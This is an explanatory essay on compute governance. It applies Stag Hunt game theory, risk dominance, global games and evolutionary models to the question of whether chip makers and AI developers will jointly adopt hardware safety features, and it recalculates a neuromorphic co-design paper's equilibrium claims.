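# Does the Stag Hunt predict that chip makers and AI developers will fail to adopt hardware safety features together?

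## The chip features and the two-player game

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are functions in or attached to a computer chip that report, prove or limit how someone uses the chip. Researchers who study AI governance propose them as a way for companies and governments to check claims about large training runs without seeing the models themselves. Some of these functions do nothing unless two firms act. A chip maker has to build the function into its hardware, and a developer (the company that trains the model) has to write software that uses it. The standard game theory model for such projects is the Stag Hunt, a game with two stable outcomes. One is better for both players but needs both to take part, and the other is safer for each. Since each side can always fall back on the safe option, the question is whether the model predicts that chip makers and AI developers will fail to adopt safety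 features together.

A signed record of a training run is the simplest example. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a scheme that the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were then working on. The central processor and the AI chip in a server each hold a secret key in protected memory. When the server starts, these keys sign a record of its software together with a temporary session key. The session key then signs any code or data the developer loads for training. To check the run, an auditor also needs the developer's detailed logs of all that software and data. If the logs match the signatures, the auditor has good evidence that the run took place as the developer claims.

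The scheme achieves little unless it has both the logs and the keys. If a developer trains with other software that keeps no logs, which the scheme does not prevent, the signatures refer to nothing that an auditor can inspect. The keys are needed because the developer could otherwise have written the logs afterwards.

Verifying more ambitious claims requires more work from the developer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) outlines a design in which a developer loading a job onto a cluster must declare, in a special format, whether the job is training or inference (running a finished model). The developer must also declare which memory locations or data packets will hold the training data and the model's weights, the numbers that the model learns. System software then checks the declaration against the code and data that pass through the machine,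 since a developer could disguise forbidden weights as harmless output. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) had earlier proposed a similar division of labour, in which firmware, the low-level code on the chip, occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights, and the developer keeps enough information about the training run to account for the snapshots.

### Five mechanisms and who must act

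Some mechanisms don't need new chips. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) count network cards and switches as relevant hardware alongside AI chips, and they point out that a change to firmware or drivers may be enough if the chip already has the right security features. Even then, the chip maker usually has to help, because many chips run only firmware signed by the manufacturer.

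Proposals for international agreements already rely on such functions. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds on-chip verification in four, cryptographic proof of training in four and licensing through firmware in three.

Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity and the software it is running, which an outsider can check remotely. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the processor signs a report with a key that traces back to a root of trust in the manufacturer's hardware, so the evidence can be no more trustworthy than the manufacturer's own security. In Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, that root consists of keys that Nvidia fuses onto the chip at manufacture, according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Only the chip maker has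 to build anything to support a statement about the chip and its firmware. A statement about training also requires the developer, because the signature covers a digital fingerprint of a file that only the developer can supply and explain.

Confidential computing means running a workload in a protected part of the hardware, called a trusted execution environment, that the machine's operator cannot read. The environment encrypts its memory so that even the operating system cannot read it, and it keeps a running measurement of the code and data that enter. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) notes that phones use such environments to guard biometric data and that cloud providers sell them to business customers. In AI governance, the hope is that a developer could prove to a regulator that a particular safety test ran, and with what result, while keeping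 the model secret. The chip maker and the data-centre operator must both act to make the environment available. In the version of Nvidia's technology that Petrie and Aarne examined, the server's central processor manages the environment, so the operator also has to install a processor that supports it. The developer still chooses whether to run a given job there and what to prove about it.

Compute metering counts the work a chip does, for instance in clock cycles or arithmetic operations. Regulators care about the total because the European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. O'Gara and colleagues describe a procedure in which the chip generates a pair of keys, shares the public key before measurement begins, and signs each reading with the private key, so that a regulator can tell a genuine reading from a forgery. The H100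 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and power, but Ansari considers them weak against a determined cheat because Nvidia designed them for debugging.

The chip maker can measure raw totals of this sort alone. Petrie and Aarne expect that hardware could read clock cycles, power draw and the number of connected chips without the developer changing its workload. Tying the total to one model is harder. In their example, a developer claims that its own data centre uses 80% of its computing for inference and 20% for training, when the whole facility is training a single model. The developer could declare each operation, but the chip maker would then need its cooperation. Alternatively, hardware could attach a running tally to all data passing between chips, so that every result carries a count of the operations that could have contributed to it. That design requires much less from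 the developer, although someone must still account for data that enters from outside, or the system must delay it.

Location verification checks which country or site a chip is in. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply, and the server times the exchange. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal has to go both ways, so a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds puts the chip no more than about 1,500 kilometres away. Using several servers narrows the area. The chip maker has to give each chip a private key that its owner cannot copy, since someone could use a copied key to answer from somewhere else. It also has to supply suitable firmware. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that nobody can add the function to chips already in use without it. The data-centre operator has to let the chips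 connect to the servers, which is awkward in a facility kept off the internet for security. The developer does not have to change its training code.

On-chip licensing goes further than reporting, because the chip works at full capacity only while it holds a valid licence. The licence is a signed message with a budget of computation and an expiry date. According to *Resourced Authority* (2026), the chip can check the expiry date without network contact. It also checks the signature against a public key in memory that the owner cannot alter, confirms that the licence names this device, and rejects any licence number it has used before. A meter then counts down the budget, and the chip stops or slows when the budget runs out. Intel already sells a similar product, Intel On Demand, in which customers buy licences to unlock processor functions. The chip maker builds the licensing mechanism, and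 the data-centre operator obtains and loads the licences, which some authority has to issue. A developer is involved only if the authority makes renewal depend on evidence about training, an arrangement that Petrie and Aarne also consider.

The game between a chip maker and a developer therefore applies to only some of the features, those used to check claims about a particular model or how it was trained. This includes training records, certificates for workloads, and metering that relies on declarations. For location verification and plain licensing, the chip maker's counterpart is an operator, who has much less software to write. Even where a two-player game fits, the players can be different firms. The main chip designer is not always needed, because another manufacturer could build the monitoring into a replacement network card. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) distinguishes the developer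 from the deployer, the firm that runs the finished model for customers, and the deployer may be the one who has to cooperate on claims about inference.

Early advocates saw adoption as an obstacle. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) called for prototypes of chips that could enforce agreed rules. The prototypes were meant to lower the barriers for hardware firms and for governments that might require the technology. Petrie and Aarne expanded the list of design goals to include a light burden on developers.

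### The Stag Hunt

The game takes its name from a story in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. In the modern version, two hunters each decide whether to hunt a stag or a hare without knowing the other's choice. A stag feeds both well but takes two to catch, while either hunter can catch a hare alone. *Neuromorphic Co-Design as a Game* (Vineyard, Severa and Aimone, 2023) applied this game to hardware and software designers, and its notation carries over to safety features. In each cell, the chip maker's payoff comes first.

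| | Developer writes the software (stag) | Developer does not (hare) |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker builds the feature (stag) | a, a | c, b |
| Chip maker does not (hare) | b, c | d, d |

If both players adopt, meaning the chip maker builds the feature and the developer uses it, each gets a. If neither adopts, each gets d, the value of business as usual. If only one adopts, it gets c and the other gets b. The payoffs are ordered a > b ≥ d > c. The gap between d and c is the lone adopter's stranded cost, the money and effort spent on a feature that no software uses or on software that no chip supports.

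In many accounts b equals d, because a hunter's chance of catching a hare does not depend on what the other hunter does. *Jump-starting coordination in a stag hunt* (2016), which models the adoption of new technology, describes this as often realistic, since the existing technology is not affected when someone tries the new one. If two hare hunters have to share the hares, b is larger than d. A real chip maker and developer are unlikely to have identical payoffs, but the game is still a Stag Hunt as long as each firm's four payoffs keep the same order.

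A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. Joint adoption is an equilibrium because a firm's payoff falls from a to b if it drops out while the other stays in. Joint non-adoption is also an equilibrium, since a firm's payoff falls from d to c if it starts building alone. The two outcomes in which only one firm adopts are not equilibria, because the adopter could raise its payoff from c to d by stopping, and the other firm could raise its payoff from b to a by joining. Joint adoption and joint non-adoption are "pure" equilibria, in which each player settles on one action. The game also has an equilibrium in which both players randomise.

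Joint adoption is payoff-dominant, meaning it gives every player more than the other equilibrium does (a is greater than d). In the other equilibrium, neither side adopts because the other does not. *Jump-starting coordination in a stag hunt* calls this a coordination failure.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does (*The Tragedy of Productivity*, 2025), so mutual defection is the only equilibrium even though both players would prefer mutual cooperation. According to *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019), players defect in the Stag Hunt because they fear their partner won't cooperate, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma because of both fear and greed.

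Fear of adopting alone may be enough to prevent joint adoption. In its strongest form, the prediction is that neither firm will adopt because not adopting is safer, even though both would do better by adopting together and both know it. A firm that stays out gets at least d, while a firm that adopts risks getting c. Neither can be sure what the other will do, a condition that game theorists call strategic uncertainty. The chip maker knows that the developer is weighing the same risk, which makes the developer less likely to adopt and gives the chip maker more reason to wait. The firms also start at the non-adoption equilibrium, because nobody has built the feature yet. *On incremental deployability* (2018) similarly treats the existing internet as an equilibrium that a new design has to dislodge. A large payoff from joint adoption does not remove the risk of adopting alone, and Vineyard and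 colleagues conclude that great potential is not enough by itself to keep hardware and software designers committed to a joint effort.

The order of the payoffs in a Stag Hunt makes both joint adoption and joint non-adoption stable, but it does not determine which one the players will reach. Predicting failure requires two further claims. The first is that players who are unsure of each other settle on the risk-dominant equilibrium, the safer one judged by what each would lose by deviating alone. The second is that non-adoption is the risk-dominant equilibrium for chip makers and developers.

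## What risk dominance means and when it is a forecast

The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced risk dominance in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988). In a game with two players and two actions each, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses from deviating alone.

In the symmetric Stag Hunt, each firm loses a − b by deviating from joint adoption and d − c by deviating from joint non-adoption. Because these losses are the same for both firms, comparing the products of the two firms' losses gives the same result as comparing one firm's losses. Stag (joint adoption) is therefore risk-dominant when a − b is greater than d − c.

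Another way to reach this condition is to ask how confident a firm has to be before it adopts. Suppose the chip maker thinks the developer will adopt with probability p. Building the feature then pays pa + (1 − p)c on average, and not building it pays pb + (1 − p)d. Building is better when p(a − b) is greater than (1 − p)(d − c), which means that p must exceed

(d − c) / (a − b − c + d).

This is the adoption threshold, the lowest probability of the other side adopting that makes adopting worthwhile. It is below one half exactly when a − b is greater than d − c. So stag is risk-dominant if a firm would adopt when it gives the other side even odds of adopting.

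Either stag or hare can be risk-dominant in a Stag Hunt, depending on the payoffs. In a version from *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* (Miękisz, 2018), each hunter's share of the stag is worth 5, a hare is worth 3, and a lone stag hunter gets nothing. A hunter who switches alone loses 2 if both were hunting stag and 3 if both were hunting hare. Stag is therefore the better choice only if the other hunter is more than 3/5 likely to choose it, which makes hare risk-dominant. If a hare is worth only 2, the payoffs keep the same order, but the losses become 3 and 2, the threshold falls to 2/5, and stag is risk-dominant.

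A large benefit lowers the threshold only if a firm forfeits it by staying out. Suppose hardware safety features made the public trust AI more, and a firm gained from this trust whenever the other side adopted them, whether or not it adopted them too. Then a and b would rise by the same amount, and the threshold would not change.

The payoffs also have to reflect each firm's attitude to risk. In *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026), the threshold that determines which equilibrium lasts depends on the players' sensitivity to risk. If the payoffs are sums of money, a cautious firm will need more confidence that others will adopt than the formula suggests, because adopting has both the best and the worst possible result.

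### When the two firms have different payoffs

If the chip maker's and the developer's payoffs differ, let A₁ and A₂ be what each loses by not adopting when the other adopts, and B₁ and B₂ what each loses by adopting when the other does not. Joint adoption is risk-dominant when A₁ × A₂ is greater than B₁ × B₂.

Each firm now has its own threshold. The chip maker's is p₁ = B₁ / (A₁ + B₁) and the developer's is p₂ = B₂ / (A₂ + B₂). Joint adoption is risk-dominant exactly when the two thresholds add up to less than one. To see why, write that condition as p₁ < 1 − p₂, or

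B₁ / (A₁ + B₁) < A₂ / (A₂ + B₂).

Multiplying out gives B₁A₂ + B₁B₂ < A₁A₂ + B₁A₂. The term B₁A₂ appears on both sides, and removing it leaves B₁B₂ < A₁A₂.

One firm's eagerness can make up for the other's reluctance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chip maker would lose 4 by dropping out of joint adoption and 6 by adopting alone, while the developer would lose 9 by dropping out and 3 by adopting alone. The chip maker's threshold is 0.6, so it would not build the feature if it thought the developer had an even chance of adopting. The developer's threshold is only 0.25. The thresholds sum to 0.85, which is less than 1, so joint adoption is risk-dominant (the losses from dropping out multiply to 36, and those from adopting alone to 18). But if the chip maker would lose only 1 by dropping out, its threshold rises to about 0.86 and the sum exceeds 1. Non-adoption then becomes risk-dominant,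 even though the developer is as eager as before.

The size of the firms does not matter here. Multiplying all of one firm's payoffs by a thousand leaves its threshold unchanged.

Harsanyi and Selten ranked payoff dominance above risk dominance, so they proposed stag as the rational choice in a Stag Hunt even where hare is risk-dominant. Harsanyi reversed this in 1995 and took risk dominance as the criterion. Predicting that players will end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium therefore requires an argument beyond the definition. Two lines of research supplied such arguments in 1993, one about players who reason carefully with slightly wrong information and the other about players who mostly learn from the past.

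### Small errors about the payoffs

In a global game, each player sees the payoffs with a small private error. Van Damme and Carlsson showed in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993) that in games with two players and two actions, as these errors shrink towards zero, players who reason carefully must both make the risk-dominant choice.

In an example from Morris and Shin's *Global Games* (2000), two players each decide whether to invest. Staying out yields 0. Investing yields θ if the other player also invests and θ − 1 if not, where θ measures how good the project is. If θ is above 1, investing is best whatever the other player does, and if θ is below 0, staying out is. In between, the game has two stable outcomes. A player does better by investing when the probability that the other invests is above a threshold of 1 − θ, so investing is risk-dominant when θ is above one half.

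Now suppose that each player sees only an estimate of θ, with a random error, and has no other information about it. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. A player whose estimate is below 0 stays out, since investing would lose money on average even with a willing partner.
2. A player whose estimate is exactly 0 thinks it equally likely that the other's estimate is lower or higher. There is at least an even chance that the other stays out, so this player stays out as well. The same holds for estimates slightly above 0.
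3. Both players can work this out, so the range of estimates at which staying out is the only sensible choice grows, and the argument repeats from the new boundary. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the boundary moves from 0 to about 0.15, then to 0.25 and 0.31.
4. The same argument runs downwards from 1, where investing is clearly best. The two boundaries meet at one half.

Each player therefore invests if its estimate is above one half and stays out if it is below, however small the errors are. Suppose both players see an estimate of 0.4. If the errors are small enough, each is almost certain that θ is above 0.2, almost certain that the other is almost certain of it, and so on for any number of rounds. Both still stay out, although joint investment would be an equilibrium if they knew θ exactly. With estimates of 0.6, both invest, even though a lone investor would lose 0.4.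 So the theorem can predict success or failure, depending on which equilibrium is risk-dominant.

The argument starts from the ends of the range, where one choice is best regardless of what the other player does. *Monotone Global Games* (Hoffmann and Sabarwal, 2018) presents a version that needs only one such end. It is easy to imagine one for a safety feature, which might turn out to be so slow or insecure that nobody should use it, or might be required by law whatever the other side does.

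A stronger restriction is that the private information has to be precise enough relative to the public information. Morris and Shin add a public estimate of θ to the example and find that the game can have several equilibria again if that estimate is precise enough. If the uncertainty left by the public estimate has a standard deviation of 0.2, their condition gives a single equilibrium when the private errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, but allows several when it is also 0.2. Public information has this effect because each player can use it to infer something about what the other believes. Morris and Shin suggest that a well-publicised investment in a run-down neighbourhood could therefore do more to attract other investors than its size would justify. A chip maker's public announcement of a feature could work in the same way.

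*Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2007) lists the criticism that the global games method can again give several equilibria when players produce prices and other public information. It is also hard to tell how precise the private and public signals are in a real case.

Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, extended the result to any number of players and actions. As the errors shrink toward zero, there is still a single outcome, but which one can depend on how the errors are distributed. Morris and Shin describe a model of currency crises with one large trader and many small ones, in which the outcome depends on whether the large trader or the small ones are better informed. This somewhat resembles a dominant chip maker facing many small customers.

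### Rare mistakes over a long time

The second line of research requires much less of the players. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) studies a population whose members play the same game repeatedly. They tend to switch to whichever action has been doing better, and now and then one of them makes a mistake or experiments. In *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993), players are drawn at random from a large population and respond to a sample of what others did in the past. In both models, if the game has two players and two actions, the population spends nearly all its time at the risk-dominant equilibrium as mistakes become rarer.

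*Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (Bergin and Lipman, 1996) illustrates the mechanism with a game in which two stag players get 8 each, two hare players get 6 each, and in a mixed pair the hare player gets 4 and the stag player gets nothing. (Here b is less than d, but the method is the same.) In each period, all players choose the best reply to what the others did in the previous period, unless they make a mistake. The threshold is 0.6, so with 100 players it takes about 40 simultaneous mistakes to tip the population from all stag to all hare, and about 60 to tip it back. Forty simultaneous mistakes are far more likely than sixty, so in the long run the population is almost always at hare.

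The long run can take an extremely long time to arrive, and the population stays where it started until a switch happens. If each of the 100 players errs independently in one period out of 100, the chance of 40 or more mistakes in a given period is less than one in 10⁵². *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) cites earlier work by Ellison on this point, and adds that the wait can be much shorter where a population moves mainly between states that are close to each other.

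Bergin and Lipman's own objection is to the 1993 models' assumption that mistakes are about equally likely in every state. If a mistake stands for an experiment, players should experiment less when they already get the game's highest payoff. In the example, suppose players err once in 100 periods in most states. If they err a little less than once in 1,000 periods when most of the population plays stag, the prediction reverses and the population spends most of its time at stag. They prove more generally that rare mistakes, at suitable rates, can support any long-run outcome that was possible without mistakes, which in a Stag Hunt includes both stable outcomes.

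As Kolstad recounts in *Evolution with endogenous mutations*, van Damme and Weibull replied in 1998 with a model in which players can give up some payoff to make fewer mistakes. They take more care where a mistake would lose them more, which makes mistakes rarer at the risk-dominant equilibrium and restores the original prediction. Kolstad argues that this result comes from assuming that players consider their payoff losses when they choose how careful to be. Either of two behaviors seems plausible for a chip maker. It might try a new feature less often when it would lose more by failing, as that assumption implies, or more often when it is dissatisfied with what it has, as Bergin and Lipman suggest.

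The prediction also depends on how players meet. *Efficient equilibrium selection in evolutionary games with random matching* (Robson and Vega-Redondo, 1996) models players who meet in random pairs and then move towards the strategy that earned more on average in the games actually played. This process selects the payoff-dominant equilibrium. In Miękisz's game, if two players try stag by mistake and happen to be paired, they earn 5 each while everyone else earns 3, and others copy them. Two mistakes can therefore be enough to move the whole population to stag, whereas leaving stag takes at least three mistakes when there are eight or more players.

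The result depends on the number of players. Miękisz shows that even under this kind of matching, the risk-dominant equilibrium wins in populations below a certain size, which depends on the payoffs. If a stag share is worth 5, a hare is worth 4.5 and a lone stag hunter gets nothing, hare wins in any population of fewer than 11. Hare also wins in very large populations if mistakes stay at a fixed low rate, because lucky pairings then matter less.

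### One chip maker and a few developers

None of these results was designed for two large companies that know each other. The table compares their main assumptions with a market that has one dominant chip maker and a few developers.

| Assumption | Which results need it | One chip maker and a few developers |
|---|---|---|
| Players choose at the same time | Global games, in the basic form | Often false. The developer can see the chip, or its specification, before writing software |
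| Players make no agreements | All of them | False. The firms negotiate and sign contracts |
| Private information about payoffs is good compared with public information | Global games | Partly true. Costs are private, while prices, specifications and laws are public |
| There are enough players for single mistakes to matter little | Evolutionary models | False |
| Mistakes are about equally likely in every state | Mailath and colleagues' and Young's models | Doubtful. Firms adopt features on purpose |
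| The game repeats for a very long time | Evolutionary models | False. A chip generation lasts a few years |

The evolutionary models fit worst, because the difference between 40 and 60 mistakes appears only in a large population. If the best-reply process that Bergin and Lipman describe has only two players, each copies what the other did last time. One mistake is then enough to upset either equilibrium, whatever the payoffs, so risk dominance no longer selects between them. With four players, thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 lead to identical behaviour, because in both cases a player adopts if at least two of the other three did.

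These models may still partly apply to smaller firms. If many developers and cloud companies choose security features largely by looking at what others use, the market could stay at non-adoption for a long time. Robson and Vega-Redondo's result would then give some hope, since one visibly successful pair could be enough to start a change. But other firms in a similar position would have to see the success and be able to copy it, and there may be few such firms where a single company designs most of the chips.

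Global games fit more closely because they work with two players and a single decision. They also capture a real difficulty, which is that the developer knows more about how much engineering time a feature would take, while the chip maker knows more about how the feature would affect performance. But the firms can talk, and the chip maker can build the feature first, so that the developer no longer has to guess whether it will. A contract goes further by changing the payoffs. If the developer promises to cover part of the chip maker's stranded cost, B₁ falls and so does the chip maker's threshold.

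Firms that negotiate may still fail to adopt the feature, because they distrust each other's promises or cannot agree on who pays. In that case, or if they never discuss the feature, the adoption thresholds are a reasonable guide to how hard it will be to start adoption. Even then, risk dominance predicts failure only if the two thresholds add up to more than one, which depends on what chip makers and developers stand to lose.

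## The published model of hardware and software co-design, recalculated

The payoff table for chip makers and developers came from a neuromorphic model that Vineyard and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States presented at a machine learning workshop in December 2023. The model also includes its own numbers and a pessimistic forecast. Neuromorphic computing means building chips and algorithms that imitate the brain. Its typical algorithm is the spiking neural network, whose artificial neurons communicate in brief pulses. In the model, one player designs hardware and the other designs algorithms, and each chooses between spiking networks (the stag) and conventional neural networks (the hare). The hardware designer's payoff is listed first.

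| | Algorithm designer: spiking | Algorithm designer: conventional |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware designer: spiking | 5, 5 | 1, 3 |
| Hardware designer: conventional | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the earlier notation, a is 5, b is 3, c is 1 and d is 2. The authors calculate the mixed equilibrium, in which each designer picks spiking networks with probability 1/3 and conventional ones with probability 2/3. They predict from this that designers will mostly pursue conventional networks, even though spiking networks promise more. When they raise a to 50 to represent a breakthrough in chips or algorithms, the probability of choosing spiking networks falls to about 0.02, and when they raise a to 500, it falls to 0.002. They call this counterintuitive and conclude that a breakthrough on one side would not be enough to bring in the other side, so the two need to plan their work together.

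They acknowledge that the numbers do not capture research costs or market value, and that a fuller model could give the two designers different payoffs. They also concede that one could swap the labels and make conventional networks the stag, since that technology is more mature. But the main difficulty is what the probability of 1/3 means.

### What the one third measures

In Vineyard and colleagues' payoff table, joint spiking is both the payoff-dominant and the risk-dominant equilibrium, although they describe joint conventional work as the risk-dominant one. Joint spiking is risk-dominant because a designer loses more by abandoning it alone (5 − 3 = 2) than by abandoning joint conventional work alone (2 − 1 = 1). A designer who thinks the other side is equally likely to choose either expects 3 from spiking and 2.5 from conventional networks. With these payoffs, the global games theorem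 and the 1993 evolutionary models would both select joint spiking.

The arithmetic behind the 1/3 is correct. In a mixed equilibrium, each player's probabilities leave the other player indifferent. If the algorithm designer chooses spiking a third of the time, the hardware designer has an expected payoff of 7/3 from either option. Above one third, spiking has the higher expected payoff, so 1/3 is the threshold for adoption, not a forecast of how often anyone will choose spiking.

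This reverses the paper's main finding. When a rises to 50, the threshold falls to 1/48, so a designer should choose spiking if the chance that the other side will choose it is above about 2.1%. The authors take the same number to mean that designers would almost never choose spiking. On their interpretation, raising a would even make both designers worse off, because the expected payoff in the mixed equilibrium falls from 2.33 to 2.02.

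The paper's third case concerns a compromise, such as a chip that handles both the matrix multiplication of conventional networks and the event-driven operation that suits spiking ones. It sets a to 10, c to 1 and d to 2, and raises b from 3 to 9. The probability rises from 0.125 to 0.5, and the paper concludes that designers choose spiking more often as the conventional option improves. The rise actually means that each designer needs more confidence that the other will choose spiking before choosing it too. Joint spiking stays risk-dominant until b reaches 9, where the two losses are equal.

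| a, b, c, d | Loss from leaving joint spiking | Loss from choosing spiking alone | Adoption threshold | Risk-dominant outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 1 | 1/3 | Spiking |
| 50, 3, 1, 2 | 47 | 1 | 1/48 | Spiking |
| 500, 3, 1, 2 | 497 | 1 | 1/498 | Spiking |
| 10, 3, 1, 2 | 7 | 1 | 1/8 | Spiking |
| 10, 8, 1, 2 | 2 | 1 | 1/3 | Spiking |
| 10, 9, 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | Tie |

The paper adds that the probability cannot exceed one half when a risk-dominance condition holds, and treats this as a cap on the drive towards spiking networks. But the condition means that joint spiking is risk-dominant, and it caps the confidence a designer needs to choose spiking. Swapping the labels, so that conventional networks are the stag, would make joint conventional work both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. The paper claims the opposite, that spiking would become the majority pursuit.

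A compromise chip probably affects the two designers differently, which a single value of b cannot show. The hardware designer can still sell the chip if the algorithm designer stays with conventional networks, so the hardware designer's c rises. The algorithm designer can run conventional networks on the chip quite well, so the algorithm designer's b rises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a stays at 10 while the hardware designer's c goes from 1 to 1.8 and the algorithm designer's b goes from 3 to 8. The hardware designer's threshold then drops from 0.125 to about 0.03 because building the chip is less risky. The algorithm designer has less reason to follow, so its threshold rises from 0.125 to 0.33.

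### Why the mixed equilibrium does not last

Suppose both designers in the original game start out expecting a 35% chance that the other will choose spiking. Spiking then pays 2.40 on average and conventional work 2.35, so both choose spiking. Each sees what the other did, becomes more confident and chooses spiking again. If they start at 30%, spiking pays 2.20 and conventional work 2.30, so both choose conventional work and, by the same process, keep choosing it. The mixed equilibrium is the boundary between these two paths. Players who started exactly on it would soon leave it by chance, because a run of rounds in which both made the same choice would shift their expectations. In any one round, both choose spiking with probability 1/9 and both choose conventional networks with probability 4/9.

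Echenique and Edlin (2004) proved this in *Mixed equilibria are unstable in games of strategic complements* for a broad class of games in which one player's higher action makes higher actions more attractive to the others. They assume that players respond to their current beliefs without trying to influence others' later actions, and that seeing high actions does not make players expect lower ones. They conclude that in two-player games with two actions, a mixed equilibrium is either the only equilibrium or unstable, apart from exceptional payoffs. A Stag Hunt has two other equilibria, so its mixed one is unstable.

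Two firms that expect to deal with each other for years may well try to influence each other. But this does little to support the mixed equilibrium, because a firm that looks ahead has an extra reason to choose spiking if its choice could lead the other firm to do the same.

The instability also explains why the published result runs in an odd direction. Raising the prize lowers the boundary, so more starting beliefs lead to joint spiking, but a designer who follows the mixed equilibrium spikes less often because that equilibrium is the boundary. Echenique (2002), in *Comparative Statics by Adaptive Dynamics and the Correspondence Principle*, showed more generally that raising such a parameter sets off learning towards higher actions, and that any prediction in the opposite direction must rely on unstable equilibria. Kets, Kager and Sandroni (2022), in *The Value of a Coordination Game*,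 likewise object that the mixed equilibrium has players choosing an action less often when its payoff improves. Holt and Goeree, in *An Experimental Study of Costly Coordination*, found that people in the laboratory respond in the ordinary direction, putting in less effort when effort cost more, although the set of equilibria had not changed.

### The case for a lasting mixture

Vineyard and colleagues might answer that the 1/3 describes a whole field of research, in which some groups choose spiking networks and others do not. If each group has small private reasons to prefer one technology, it can choose deliberately and the field can still look like a random mixture to an outsider. Harsanyi proposed this interpretation of mixed equilibria. Echenique and Edlin show that such a mixture is also unstable if the private differences are small compared with the initial error in players' beliefs.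 They cite work by Sandholm in which the mixture is stable when the error is smaller than the private differences.

Even a stable mixture of this kind would be unlikely to produce the paper's main result. Suppose the field has settled at 1/3 and a breakthrough then raises a to 50. Designers still expect a one-in-three chance of finding a partner, which is far above the new threshold of 1/48. They will choose spiking unless they have very strong private reasons not to, and the field will move away from the new mixed equilibrium.

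*Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber, 2023) offers a better defence. It models a large population in which newcomers observe a few others and choose the best reply to that sample. If everyone uses the same sample size (larger than one), every mixed outcome is unstable. But a mixture can last if some people rely on a couple of observations while others have good data.

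To apply Arigapudi and colleagues' model to the co-design payoffs, suppose that 55% of designers look at two others and the remaining 45% know almost exactly what the whole field is doing. A designer in the first group chooses spiking if at least one of the two does, since one in two exceeds the threshold of 1/3. The well-informed designers wait until the true share passes 1/3. From a small start, spiking spreads through the first group until about 18% of the whole field uses it. It stops there because many samples of two still contain no one who uses it, and the well-informed designers never join because 18% is below 1/3. Arigapudi and colleagues prove that the stable outcomes are the same if hardware and algorithm designers form two separate populations with identical payoffs and sampling habits.

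So a field could remain divided for a long time, with most designers on the conventional side. This is the pessimistic picture Vineyard and colleagues had in mind, although the share is 18%, not 33%. Raising the prize to 50 has the opposite effect from the one they describe. The well-informed designers now join when the rising share passes about 2%, and the whole field moves to spiking. The defence also requires many designers on each side, which fits a research community better than a market with one dominant chip maker.

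### What survives, and payoffs that would support the forecast

The mutual dependence in the model does not rely on the mixed equilibrium. Joint conventional work remains an equilibrium even if a is 500, because a designer who chooses spiking alone still gets 1 instead of 2. A larger prize makes designers willing to act on a smaller chance of finding a partner, but it does not create that chance. The paper's advice to develop chips and algorithms together follows from this mutual dependence alone.

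They also give historical examples. The mathematics for training neural networks existed well before graphics processors made large networks practical. Later, hardware designers built chips around the networks then used for images, but the transformer, the design behind today's language models, made different demands on hardware. Chips take so long to develop that a better algorithm may appear before a chip optimised for the known one is ready.

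Kets and colleagues give another reason why a large prize may not be enough. In their model, players start with an impulse to invest or not, then repeatedly work out their best reply to what someone with the other player's likely impulse would do. Better payoffs never make investment less likely. But if people start out strongly disinclined to invest and are guided partly by past behaviour, investment may stay low for a very long time unless the subsidy is very large.

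*Strategic Considerations for Neuromorphic Computing* (2024), a later paper by the Sandia researchers, keeps the same payoffs and the same reading of the mixed equilibrium. It adds a Colonel Blotto game, in which two players divide their resources among several battlefields, in this case computing tasks. A general-purpose processor that spreads its resources evenly beats a specialised graphics processor by three tasks to two, but loses if the tasks the graphics processor does well are worth more. A neuromorphic chip with a similar but weaker specialisation also beats the general-purpose processor under that weighting, but loses to the graphics processor. The paper concludes that neuromorphic chips need algorithms of their own. In terms of the Stag Hunt, the high value of *a* depends on finding such algorithms, and a spiking chip that only runs conventional networks may never reach it.

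Other payoffs would support the pessimistic forecast. If a lone spiking designer gets −1 instead of 1, with the other published numbers unchanged, the losses are 2 for leaving joint spiking and 3 for choosing spiking alone. The threshold rises to 3/5, and joint conventional work becomes risk-dominant. Under the published reading, this added danger would make designers choose spiking more often than before, 60% of the time. Joint conventional work also becomes risk-dominant if c stays at 1 but b rises to 4.5, so that a designer who sticks with conventional networks gets most of the benefit of the other's spiking work. The losses are then 0.5 and 1, and the threshold is 2/3.

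Both examples depend on a, the payoff from joint spiking, being modest. Joint spiking becomes risk-dominant again once a exceeds 6 in the example with c at −1, and once a exceeds 5.5 in the example with b at 4.5. If a is 50 and b is still 3, a designer's stranded cost would have to exceed 47 before joint conventional work became risk-dominant.

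## What chip makers and model developers each gain and lose

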